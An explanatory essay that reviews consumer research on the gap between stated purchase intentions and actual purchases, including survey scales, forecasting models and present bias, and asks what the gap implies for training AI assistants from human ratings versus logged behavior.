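# The intention-behavior gap in consumer research and what it means for learning human preferences in AI

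## The gap between intention and behavior, and why it matters for AI

The intention-behavior gap is the mismatch between what people say they will do and what they then do. For example, a shopper might tell a market researcher that she will definitely buy a new car within six months, but still be driving the old one when that time is up. She may have been sincere. Consumer researchers have studied this gap for more than sixty years because firms rely partly on such answers to decide what to launch and how to sell it. Developers of AI assistants now face a related problem. They too learn what people want partly from what people say and partly from what people do, and they have to decide how to interpret the two when they disagree.

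### What firms ask shoppers

The shopper's answer is a purchase intention, which in market research means a person's answer to a question about how likely they are to buy something within a given time. The researcher names a product and a period, and usually offers five replies. Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers’ Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, gives the typical wording, here from the lowest reply to the highest:

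1. Definitely will not buy
2. Probably will not buy
3. May or may not buy
4. Probably will buy
5. Definitely will buy

The shopper chose 5. A firm testing a new product adds up replies like hers to judge whether enough people would buy it to justify a launch, and then to decide on things like price and advertising. For products already on sale, managers use the replies as an early sign of demand and to estimate how a marketing campaign will affect sales. The practice is very common. Morwitz cites a 1989 study by Jamieson and Bass in which 70 to 90 percent of research firms' clients said they regularly measured and used purchase intentions.

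Asking people whether they would buy a product remains standard. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could stand in for survey respondents, using 57 surveys that one large personal-care company had run on product ideas, with 9,300 respondents in all. The average reply across the surveys was 4.0, "probably will buy", and the averages for single products had a standard deviation of only 0.1. A firm that ranks its ideas by this question is therefore often choosing on differences of a tenth of a point.

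Morwitz uses a car buyer much like this shopper to show how an honest intention can go unfulfilled. The buyer may lose her job or need a major house repair, the model she wanted may arrive late, or interest rates may rise. Less often, someone who didn't plan to buy a car wrecks his old one and has to replace it. Psychologists find the same imbalance well beyond shopping. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report that the gap comes mainly from people who intend to act but don't, whom they call "inclined abstainers". Intentions still help predict later behavior, with an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

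### Intentions, preferences and ratings

Saying that the shopper "didn't really want" the car conflates several things she might have told or shown the researcher, and these can differ.

A consumer's answer on a five-point purchase-intention scale is a forecast of her own behavior, but "intention" can also mean other things. In *Intentions Are Plural*, Söderlund and Öhman (2005) distinguish intentions as expectations ("it is likely that I will"), plans ("I have decided to") and wants ("I wish to"). They asked 103 people about returning to a restaurant they had recently visited, with separate questions for each sense, and the answers fitted a model with three distinct factors better than the single label would suggest. One of the paper's examples is a person who wants a Mercedes but does not expect ever to own one. The usual purchase-intention question is about likelihood, so it measures expectation,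 and someone who wants a car she cannot afford should honestly choose 1.

A preference is a ranking of options. Suppose the researcher had also shown the shopper a hybrid and a petrol model, each with a price, and she had picked the hybrid without buying it. That would be a stated preference, which is a preference inferred from what a person says, including answers about hypothetical choices.

A revealed preference is one inferred from a choice that has real consequences for the chooser. Suppose a woman says she prefers hybrids to petrol cars and expects to buy one, but then her roof leaks and she spends her car savings on repairing it. Her choice shows that, given her budget and the leak, she ranked a dry house above a new car. It doesn't show which kind of car she preferred, because she never chose between them. Her forecast was wrong, but her stated ranking of the two cars may still have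 been right.

A considered preference is what a person would endorse on reflection, informed and with experience of the result. A year later, with a sound roof and a string of repair bills for the old car, she might think she chose well, or wish she had borrowed the money and done both. We can't determine which from her survey answers or her payment to the roofer. Economists have a similar idea. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts revealed preferences with "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests. Sometimes the two coincide, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Its example of a case where they may differ is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate such stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reveal confusion about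 risk more than any taste for it.

Ratings are another kind of answer that matters for AI. If the shopper had test-driven the hybrid and scored it eight out of ten, she would have been judging something she had already seen, not predicting a purchase or ranking the hybrid against anything else. Söderlund and Öhman also distinguish satisfaction, which is a present evaluation, from intention, which concerns a future act. A shopper can give a car a high score without intending to buy it.

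### How AI assistants learn from people

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more text. Developers train the model further to make it a good assistant, and much of this training depends on evidence about which responses people like. The evidence comes in three main kinds.

To rate a response, a person reads it and gives it a score, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The public PRISM dataset is a large collection of such ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) describes how 1,396 participants first reported how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

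In a comparison, a person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. This person is often a paid annotator, not the user who made the request.

Logged behavior is a record of what users do, such as whether they continue a conversation, come back, copy an answer or buy something, and it can be collected without asking them anything. It overlaps somewhat with ratings, since products also log thumbs-up clicks. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), for instance, classes copying, liking and sharing together as "implicit feedback", although someone who clicks "like" is judging the response, while someone who copies it may only need the text.

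Developers usually use such evidence to change an assistant through a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments to score AI responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the assistant so that its responses get high predicted scores.

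Imagine that a user asks which car would suit a family of four, and that the assistant drafts two replies, a table of twelve models and a short recommendation of one. An annotator prefers the recommendation. The reward model takes in the conversation together with each reply and puts out a number for each. If the table gets the higher number, training shifts the reward model so that the recommendation scores better next time. After a great many such pairs it can score replies that no annotator has ever read. (The formula that links the scores to the choices is one that market researchers also use in conjoint analysis, a method for inferring the value of a product's features from choices among whole products.)

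The last stage is trial and error. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely. No person judges each response, so the assistant learns mostly from a prediction of human judgment. Any flaw in the original judgments, or in how the reward model extends them to new cases, passes into the assistant.

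Developers can combine all three kinds of evidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters that it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Other models learned from real traffic to predict what a user would do after a given response, such as give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes. Meta's stated goal was to raise engagement, which is a behavior, yet it gave the annotators' comparisons the main role and the user signals a supporting one. Its reason was that the signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, while it could control the quality of the comparisons.

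### From the gap to an argument about AI

Someone who knows the consumer research might think that Meta had its priorities the wrong way round. The thought can be set out as an argument:

1. What people say predicts poorly what they do.
2. Where the two differ, behavior is the better guide to what people want.
3. The ratings and comparisons that developers use to train AI are statements of this kind.
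4. So developers should build AI from behavior instead.

Parts of this argument already appear in AI research. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a shopping assistant on conversations from a deployed service that ended in a purchase. The assistant earns more reward the higher it ranks the item the customer eventually bought. They apply premise 2 by treating a purchase as reliable evidence that the assistant met the customer's needs. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) report a more direct test. They asked people to choose between lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent predicted people's later choices somewhat better from thirteen earlier choices than from the written instructions.

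In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that human raters judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, so an AI system cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They want rewards based on measured results such as exam scores, heart rates or sales, but they also count a user's report that a cake tasted good. They therefore accept judgments made after the result, which include a good deal of what people say.

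Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites the gap between people's stated preferences and their behavior as a reason to doubt that preferences are a sound basis for AI at all. Li does not recommend relying on behavior instead, and adds that circumstances can push people into actions that do not match their values.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 is about measurement. It would fail if people's answers, though imperfect, predicted behavior well enough for the purpose at hand, or better than anything else a firm could use. Premise 2 is about what behavior means, and no correlation between what people say and what they do can establish it. Evidence against it would include cases like the worker with her savings in one stock and, in a different way, the shopper who would have bought the car if it had reached the showroom.

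Premise 3 is a matter of classification, and researchers already disagree about it. Chen and Zheng treat the priorities people reported in advance as stated preferences and the ratings as revealed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues treat annotators' judgments much like survey answers, with the same known faults, including answers from people who have no real opinion. If the first classification is right, the consumer evidence counts against asking users what they value, but not against using their ratings.

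The conclusion that developers should learn from behavior instead of statements could be wrong even if all three premises were true. Logged behavior is also incomplete evidence. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* models a copied answer as the result of the user both liking it and bothering to act, so the absence of a copy does not show dislike. A developer could also accept that statements are flawed and use behavior to correct them, or use each for what it does best. Zhang and colleagues do something like the latter. They train their shopping assistant on purchases, then train it again on what customers said during the conversation, because a purchase is rare, comes late and does not explain why the earlier suggestions failed.

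## How well purchase intentions predict purchases

According to Premise 1, what people say is a poor predictor of what they do. Whether that is true of purchase intentions depends on what a firm wants to learn from them. It might want to know whether people who intend to buy do so more often than other people, which is a question of correlation. It might want to know whether the stated chances are accurate, so that about 70 percent of the people who give themselves a 70 percent chance of buying do buy. Or it might want to know whether persuading more people to intend a purchase would lead more people to buy, which is a question of causation.

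Intentions can predict purchases well in one sense and poorly in another. If every shopper stated double her real chance of buying a car, intentions would rank shoppers perfectly, but a forecast that took them at face value would be double the actual sales. A firm could fix this by halving every stated chance. This is a simple case of calibration, which means correcting one kind of answer by its measured relation to a later outcome. And if wealth alone led people both to intend to buy cars and to buy them, intentions would predict purchases well, but an advertisement that raised intentions might not sell any cars.

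### Intenders and everyone else

Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw (1988), in *The Theory of Reasoned Action*, found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behavior over 87 behaviors, the same as the later average over 422 studies. Intentions therefore account for about 28 percent of the variation in behavior (the square of the correlation). Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, in *Implementation intentions*, point out that this is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. Sheeran and Webb add that intentions predict behavior better than attitudes, social norms or personality traits do.

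Prestwich and colleagues cite a 2002 review by Sheeran of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 percent of the people who intended to act did not, while 7 percent of those who did not intend to act acted anyway. A correlation between intention and behavior doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the same percentages held for a purchase, and that 100 people out of 1,000 intended to make it.

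| | Bought | Did not buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to buy | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Did not intend to buy | 63 | 837 | 900 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The 100 people who intend to buy are more than seven times as likely to do so as the other 900 (53 percent against 7). Yet 63 of the 116 purchases, or 54 percent, come from people who had no intention of buying, because that group is so much larger. This complicates the finding that the gap comes mainly from people who intend to act and don't. The finding holds for the rates here, since 47 percent of intenders fail to buy and only 7 percent of the others buy. But by head count, the 63 unexpected buyers outnumber the 47 intenders who failed to buy. If most of the 1,000 had intended to buy, at the same rates, the intenders who failed to buy would outnumber the unexpected buyers.

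A manager who only needs a sales total could count the intenders and forecast 100 purchases. That is fairly close to the actual 116, because the intenders who didn't buy are mostly offset by the buyers who hadn't intended to. But if the manager wanted to send brochures to future buyers, a list of intenders would leave out more than half of them.

Juster (1966), in *Empirical Evidence*, followed American households that had told the Census Bureau in July 1964 whether they expected to buy a car. They bought 67 cars over the next six months, but only 25 of these (37 percent) went to households that had said they would definitely, would probably or might buy one within the coming year.

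### Asking for a probability

Juster thought the question was part of the problem. A woman who sees a 30 percent chance that she will buy a car can honestly say she has no plans to, and a survey about plans then groups her with people who would never buy one. So interviewers went back to the same households, mostly within days, and asked them to rate their chances of buying on a scale from 0 to 10.

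Each point on this scale, now known as the Juster scale, has both a phrase and odds. A 10 is "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", a 5 is "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)" and a 0 is "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)". In an earlier trial near Detroit, only the midpoint was labeled with a number, 50-50, and answers bunched there. The bunching disappeared once every point had its own odds.

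The new question separated likely buyers from unlikely ones among the 300 non-intenders, who made 32 purchases in all. The 180 who said they had no chance of buying within six, twelve or 24 months made 8 purchases, a rate of about 4 percent. The other 120 made 24, a rate of 20 percent. Many of the purchases that looked like surprises in the first survey were therefore ones people had thought possible and would have mentioned if asked.

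Among households that intended to buy, the six-month scale did little to predict which ones bought. This may not mean much, because there were only a few dozen such households and a car industry strike that autumn had made new cars scarce.

Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, give another reason to ask about probability: it covers unplanned purchases. Hardly anyone plans to buy a candy bar next month, but many people know they probably will. The paper also cites a 1991 review by Day and colleagues, based partly on two New Zealand studies, which concluded that the Juster scale predicts purchases substantially better than other intention scales. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, also recommend that surveys ask for probabilities.

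### Too high or too low

*Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys* (Juster, 1966) notes that if people state their chances of buying accurately, the average of their answers forecasts the share who will buy. In the 1964 survey, the average stated chance of buying a car within six months was 12 percent, but 17 percent of households bought one. People had understated their chances on average, even though a strike should have reduced purchases.

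A later survey overestimated car purchases instead of underestimating them. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, analyzed the answers of 2,000 households from late 1988. Nearly 10 percent said they intended to buy a car within twelve months, but only 5 percent did. These households had said when they intended to buy, not how likely they were to buy, so the two results may differ partly because of the question. Either way, a firm can't correct every survey by subtracting a fixed amount on the assumption that people always exaggerate.

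Some of the gap between stated intentions and purchases may arise when analysts convert survey replies into probabilities. They commonly space the replies evenly, so that on a five-point scale "extremely unlikely" becomes 10 percent, "somewhat likely" 70 percent and "extremely likely" 90 percent. *Do Survey Response Scales Accurately Measure Customer Intentions?* (Brownback, 2026) describes two surveys, each of about 1,200 Americans, that asked what probabilities people attached to such phrases. Respondents generally put the "likely" replies lower than even spacing implies and the "unlikely" ones higher. They disagreed most about "extremely likely". An analyst who reads that reply as 90 percent may therefore expect more purchases than shoppers meant to predict, and blame them for not following through. The surveys did not track what people later did, so they can't show how much of the gap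 this explains.

### Morrison's model

Donald Morrison's 1979 paper *Purchase Intentions and Purchase Behavior* proposed a model that separates the ways a stated intention can mislead. Armstrong and colleagues list three: the answer contains random error, the true intention may change after the survey, and the average answer may be systematically too high or too low.

The model assumes that each person has a true probability of buying, which the researcher can't observe. The person's survey answer is a noisy measure of that probability. On a five-point scale, someone with a true probability of 0.6 answers as if they had tossed a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, tossed it four times in all, and reported the number of heads, from zero ("definitely will not buy") to four ("definitely will buy"). The randomness reflects that the same person might well tick "probably" one day and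 "definitely" the next. The model also assumes that true probabilities across the population follow a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β.

Let *s* be the answer converted to a number from 0 to 1, and *m* the average true probability in the population. The best estimate of one respondent's true probability is then a weighted average of the two:

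estimate = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = 4 / (4 + α + β)

This is regression to the mean. Some people who give the highest answer have a lower true probability and happened to answer high that day, and no one can have a true probability above 1 to offset them. Juster made the same point about households that say they are certain to buy. Unforeseen events can only make them less likely to buy, and any error in measuring their chances must be an overestimate. At the bottom of the scale, these effects work in the opposite direction.

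The other two problems each add a step. With probability *r*, something happens after the survey and the respondent draws a new true probability at random from the population. Finally, the model subtracts the systematic bias, *b*:

chance of buying = (1 − *r*) × estimate + *r* × *m* − *b*

A shopper who answers "definitely will buy", which market researchers call the top box, has an *s* of 1. With invented values of 1 for α and 3 for β, the population average is 0.25 and the weight *w* is one half.

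1. Random error: her estimated true probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625.
2. Later change: if one person in five draws a new intention, her chance falls to 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.55.
3. Systematic bias: if answers run ten percentage points too high on average, her chance is 0.45.

So someone who says she will "definitely" buy has a 45 percent chance of buying, even though she has answered honestly throughout. By the same steps, someone who says "definitely will not buy" has a 5 percent chance.

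The first two steps pull individual predictions toward the average without changing the average itself, so only the bias changes the total. In the example, the average answer is 25 percent but 15 percent of people buy, and the bias *b* accounts for the whole difference. A firm forecasting total sales therefore needs a good estimate of the bias, while a firm trying to identify individual buyers must also account for noise and changes of plan.

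The model implies a straight-line relation between stated intention and the chance of buying. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, found such a line for durable goods. For branded packaged goods the line had a kink, which suggests that an intention has to pass some threshold before it relates to purchases as it does for durable goods. Armstrong and colleagues describe a later version of the model, by Albert Bemmaor, that allows for intenders and non-intenders changing their minds at different rates.

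Sun and Morwitz built a more detailed model of individuals, which also used facts about each household such as its income and the age of its car. Their model correctly classified 94 percent of the people who said they intended to buy a car as buyers or non-buyers, compared with 80 percent for Morrison's model, though they tested theirs on the same data they had used to fit it. Allowing for exaggerated answers improved the fit more than allowing for later changes in circumstances. They estimated that less educated respondents were more likely to exaggerate.

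### Changing intentions

None of this shows that intentions cause purchases. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, looked for evidence of causation in 47 experiments. Each had assigned people at random either to a treatment that succeeded in raising their intentions or to a control group, and had then compared what the two groups did. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. (The standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another, which puts intentions and behavior on a common scale.)

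The experiments seem to be in line with the correlation of 0.53, though Prestwich and colleagues take them to mean that intentions control behavior less than the correlations had suggested. If the correlation were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behavior by about 0.53 × 0.66, or 0.35, which is almost exactly what happened. The comparison is rough, since the correlations and the experiments cover different behaviors, and a treatment that raises intentions may also affect behavior in other ways.

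A marketing campaign that raises purchase intentions in a test will probably raise purchases by less. It is hard to say how much less, because this literature comes mainly from social and health psychology. Raising intentions has a smaller effect when people lack control over the behavior. For example, a shopper persuaded to want a car may still be unable to get a loan.

### The effect of being asked

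Every participant in a study of intentions has been asked what they intend to do, and being asked can affect what they do. Sun and Morwitz cite two earlier studies in which consumers who had taken an intentions survey became more likely to buy than similar consumers who had not. In one of these studies, the effect was weaker among people with more experience of the product.

Asking can also strengthen the link between intention and behavior, an effect called self-generated validity. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) studied it in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* In simplified form, their model is:

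purchase = *a* + *c* × *I* + *d* × *M* + *e* × *I* × *M*

Here *I* is the intention a person had before any survey, and *M* is 1 if a researcher asked about it and 0 otherwise. The term with *d* is the effect of being asked that is the same for everyone, and *e* is self-generated validity. A one-point difference in intention corresponds to a difference in purchases of *c* among people who weren't asked and *c* + *e* among people who were. If *e* is positive, the survey makes intentions look like better predictors than they would be without it.

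Estimating *e* is difficult because no one knows the intentions of people who never took the survey. Chandon and colleagues used the surveyed consumers to learn how intentions relate to other information available for both surveyed and unsurveyed consumers, and from this they predicted everyone's intentions before the survey. They then compared how strongly the predicted intentions correlated with later purchases in each group. Across three large field studies, the correlation was on average 58 percent greater among surveyed consumers than among similar unsurveyed consumers.

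If the usual correlation of 0.53 were inflated by the same 58 percent, the correlation among people who weren't surveyed would be about 0.34, and intentions would account for 11 percent of the variation in their behavior instead of 28 percent. This is only an indication of the possible size of the effect, because the 58 percent comes from three particular settings. The effect matters most when a firm surveys a few thousand people and applies the results to millions who weren't surveyed.

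### Intentions against past sales

A firm that distrusts shoppers' stated intentions could forecast from their past purchases instead. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two approaches on four data sets: French cars from the late 1970s and 1980s, American cars from the early 1960s, American cars from the late 1980s, and American wireless telephone service from the mid-1990s. The forecasts ranged from two to fourteen months ahead.

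The researchers' benchmark for cars was that sales would stay at the previous period's level. For wireless service, which was growing, they also extended half of the past growth rate. They compared these benchmarks with four methods of forecasting from intentions. One, based on Morrison's model, subtracted the bias found in the previous period from the average stated intention. Another assumed that intenders and non-intenders would each buy at the same rate as in the previous period.

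All four methods beat the benchmark in every data set and over every time span. Averaging the four forecasts was more accurate than the typical single method and cut the benchmark's error by about a third. In France, where roughly a fifth of the sample bought a car each year, the benchmark's forecast of the number of buyers was off by an average of about 3.3 percent, and the combined forecast by less than 2.5 percent.

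All of these methods used past purchases to correct the intentions, so the test compared forecasts based on past sales alone with forecasts based on both past sales and stated intentions. The results show that stated intentions contained useful information that past sales did not, but uncorrected intentions might not have predicted purchases better than past sales. The evidence is also limited, because two of the four data sets, the American car series, allowed only three forecasts in one case and four in the other.

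An earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars (1997) had found that past sales predicted purchases of cars and houses better than intentions did. To find out why the results differed, Armstrong and colleagues applied their own approach to the earlier data and the earlier approach to their own data. Whichever approach they used, past sales gave better forecasts on the earlier data and intentions gave better forecasts on their own.

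Armstrong and colleagues doubted the quality of the earlier survey, which came from the Conference Board, an American business research organization. Households could answer only yes, no or maybe, and the survey didn't record what they went on to buy, so Lee and colleagues had to compare the answers with national sales figures. A possible weakness of the newer study is that it took intentions and purchases from the same people. Asking people about their intentions can make them more likely to act on them, an effect called self-generated validity, and this could have made intentions look more predictive than they are. Armstrong and colleagues tested this for wireless service, using sales figures from other households and from a firm that tracked the whole market, and intentions still gave the better forecasts.

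Premise 1 is therefore too strong for established and fairly expensive products. People's stated intentions predict their purchases imperfectly, but a firm with past sales data can often forecast better by also using them. Two studies conflict on how good a survey has to be for this to be true.

### Which products, and how far ahead

Armstrong and colleagues repeat a list of conditions under which intentions should be useful: the purchase matters to the buyer, the buyer has a plan and can carry it out, and new information is unlikely to change the plan. The survey also has to reach the person who makes the decision and get a correct answer. A household that means to replace its car within six months fits this description well, much better than one considering a kind of product it has never owned.

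The comparison between cars and personal computers in Sun and Morwitz bears this out. The computer survey dates from January 1986, when few homes had one. After removing the estimated exaggeration from people's answers, they found a correlation between true intentions and purchases of 0.74 for cars and 0.54 for computers. (These are not comparable with the 0.53 from psychology, which uses answers as people gave them.)

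In the computer survey, intentions also matched purchases more closely for the first six months than for the next six. About 7.5 percent of households said they would buy a computer within six months, and 6.7 percent did. Another 14 percent said they would buy one in the six months after that, but only 5.5 percent of households did. For wireless service, too, the advantage of intentions over past sales was smallest in forecasts a full year ahead.

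Newness seems to weaken the link between intentions and purchases more as time passes. *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (Alexander, 2008) scored 28 communication and entertainment products by how new they seemed to consumers. A "really new" product lets people do things they couldn't easily do before, but requires them to change their habits and leaves them unsure what they will gain. People were less likely to intend to acquire a really new product within six months than an improved version of something familiar, and those who did intend to were less likely to follow through. The difference in follow-through was small soon after the survey and grew over the following months.

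One reason may be that intentions toward unfamiliar things are less settled. Sheeran and Webb conclude that the best predictor of acting on an intention is its stability, meaning that people give the same answer when asked again later. Experience with a behavior helps stabilize intentions, but only up to a point, since people who have done something very often may do it out of habit whatever they intend.

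Purchase intentions are thus least reliable for really new products, for which firms also have the least other evidence. Firms have no past sales of these products to extrapolate from or to use in correcting the intentions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about new products from their own results, and suggest that researchers compare intentions for such products with other methods, such as expert opinion.

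## Why people do not do what they said they would

Premise 2 of the argument for building AI from behavior is that when people's statements and behavior differ, their behavior is the better guide to what they want. Whether that is true depends on why the two differ. If a shopper promised to buy recycled paper towels only to please an interviewer, her promise is poor evidence of what she wants. But if she meant it and the shop had run out, what she bought instead is the misleading evidence.

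The table sorts the main causes of the gap by this test. "What the person wants" here means their considered preference, the one they would still hold after reflection.

| Cause | Example | Worse guide to what the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Social approval | A shopper tells an interviewer she will buy recycled paper towels because it sounds good | The statement |
| New circumstances or information | A man plans to buy a phone, then reads that its battery soon fails | The statement, because it is out of date |
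| Obstacles | A woman wants oat milk, but the shop has sold out | The act |
| Forgetting and habit | A man means to try a cheaper coffee, but picks up his usual brand without thinking | Usually the act |
| Weak self-control | A woman who planned to order a salad orders a pizza | Disputed |
| Poor forecasting | A man buys a year's gym membership and goes four times | Disputed |

### The clearer cases

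People who give answers to win approval may partly believe them. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behavior less well when they rest on social pressure than when they rest on a person's own beliefs about the consequences of acting. People may also distort their reports of past behavior. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite a review in which intentions and people's sense of control together explained 31 percent of the variation in self-reported behavior but only 20 percent of the variation in objectively measured behavior. Poor memory could account for some of that difference. The desire for approval can also influence behavior itself, as when someone buys a hybrid because the neighbors will see it.

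A stated intention may have been sound when the person made it, even if new information later changed their mind. The man who wanted the phone would still endorse his old plan given what he knew then, but would also endorse dropping it now. A firm can get some warning of such changes by asking people twice. Conner and Norman call an intention strong if it lasts, resists attempts to change it, affects how the person takes in new information, and guides behavior. They report that across seven studies of physical activity, the correlation between intentions and behavior was 0.60 when intentions were stable and 0.27 when they were not, which means that intentions explained 36 percent of the variation in behavior in the first case and 7 percent in the second. Some unstable answers may come from carelessness rather than a change of mind.

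When an obstacle makes an option unavailable, a person's failure to choose it doesn't show that she didn't want it. Conner and Norman cite an analysis of 36 tests which found that behavior followed intentions more closely among people who felt in control of the behavior. The slope linking intention to behavior was 0.56 when perceived control was high and 0.42 when it was low. Some studies also find a weaker link among poorer people, perhaps because the same goal takes more of their money and time. If so, a researcher who inferred what people want from their behavior alone would misread poorer people more often.

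Some obstacles are partly choices. Prestwich and colleagues cite a study in which 45 percent of the people who failed to exercise as they had intended said they were too busy. They may have had no free time, or preferred to spend what they had on something else.

People often forget to do what they intended. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 percent of healthy young participants forgot to do something they intended to do after a delay of only five seconds, and 24 percent forgot when they had to divide their attention. Among women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so, 70 percent gave forgetting as the reason, according to Prestwich and colleagues. That figure may be too high, because "I forgot" is easier to say than "I decided it wasn't worth it". Still, someone who forgets has made no choice from which to infer a preference.

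Habit is a little harder to classify. A shopper who picks up his usual coffee without thinking doesn't weigh it against the cheaper brand. But he may have formed the habit by trying several brands and liking this one best. In that case, his purchases over the years are decent evidence of his taste, even if today's purchase adds no new evidence.

### If-then plans as a test of sincerity

A reminder at the right moment should help people who forget to act or miss their chance much more than it helps people who never meant what they said. Psychologists can roughly test this with implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if this happens, then I will do that". The coffee drinker might decide, "If I reach the coffee shelf, then I will pick up the cheaper brand." Prestwich and colleagues explain that such a plan makes people quicker to notice the moment for acting and makes their response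 more automatic.

In one experiment, participants could collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half of them made an if-then plan for collecting it. The others made a plan for spending it, which gave them equally good reason to think about the coupon but didn't help them get it. Of those who planned the collection, 80 percent picked up the coupon, compared with 50 percent of the others. If the two groups were otherwise alike, planning the collection would have been enough for 30 of every 50 people who failed to collect the coupon without such a plan. The plan didn't make the coupon more valuable, so most of those people had probably wanted it.

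Later research has lowered the estimate of how much if-then plans help. A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies, cited by Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations in the 373 that clearly used if-then plans. With an effect of 0.43, the average person with a plan does better than about two-thirds of people without one.

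The newest estimate for an everyday consumer behavior is smaller. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) combined 12 comparisons covering 2,399 adults. Researchers encouraged everyone to eat more fruit and vegetables but helped only some of them make if-then plans. Those with plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day than the others, or about one extra portion every three or four days. The true average difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.48 portions a day. The paper also reports that earlier estimates for healthy eating fell from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 and then 0.26, or 0.12 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

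If-then plans show that some failed intentions were sincere, but not how many. The experiments on fruit and vegetables all relied on self-reports, and people who have written down a plan may be reluctant to admit that they ignored it. A plan may also pressure people into doing something they don't much care about, because they told a researcher exactly when they would do it. But Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects among people who were highly motivated to reach the goal, which counts against pressure as the whole explanation. This is what one would expect if plans mostly help people do what they already want to do.

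A failed plan is not good evidence of insincerity either, because a sincere person's plan to buy oat milk will still fail if the store has run out. A person can also sincerely intend something she would reject on reflection, such as a crash diet. A plan that helps her stick to the diet would make her do what she said she would, but neither her statement nor her behavior would be closer to what she would prefer on reflection.

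### Choosing for now and for later

The disputed cases in the table are those in which people had the chance to do what they had said, remembered it, and did something else. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) studied such choices with film rentals in *Mixing virtue and vice*. Participants picked three films from a list of 14 highbrow and 10 lowbrow ones, and those who chose each film on the day they would rent it took more lowbrow films than those who chose all three in advance (described in Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008, *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*). When people picked a film for the same evening, 66 percent chose a lowbrow one, compared with 37 percent for an evening a week away and 29 percent for two weeks away (reported in Bushong, 2022, *Applications of Present Bias*).

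Economists often explain this by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes. In a model by David Laibson, which Milkman and colleagues use in their review, a person counts immediate pleasure in full but multiplies all later pleasure by a fraction, β. The full model also includes ordinary discounting of the future, which is omitted here. Their example is a choice between *Jurassic Park*, which is more fun to watch, and *Schindler's List*, which is more rewarding afterward. Suppose *Jurassic Park* gives a viewer 6 units of enjoyment during the film and 1 afterward, while *Schindler's List* gives her 3 during and 5 afterward. Suppose also that β is one half.

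- Choosing for tonight, she values *Jurassic Park* at 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 and *Schindler's List* at 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5.
- Choosing for next week, she values *Jurassic Park* at 0.5 × (6 + 1) = 3.5 and *Schindler's List* at 0.5 × (3 + 5) = 4.

She therefore orders *Schindler's List* for next week, but when the evening comes she would rather watch *Jurassic Park*, although neither film has changed.

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) looked for this pattern in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by mail. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, had up to three at home at a time, and paid no late fees. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. Volunteers rated the extent to which each of 500 films was one people feel they should watch or one they want to watch, and the researchers used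 these ratings to estimate a score for each film in the rest of the library.

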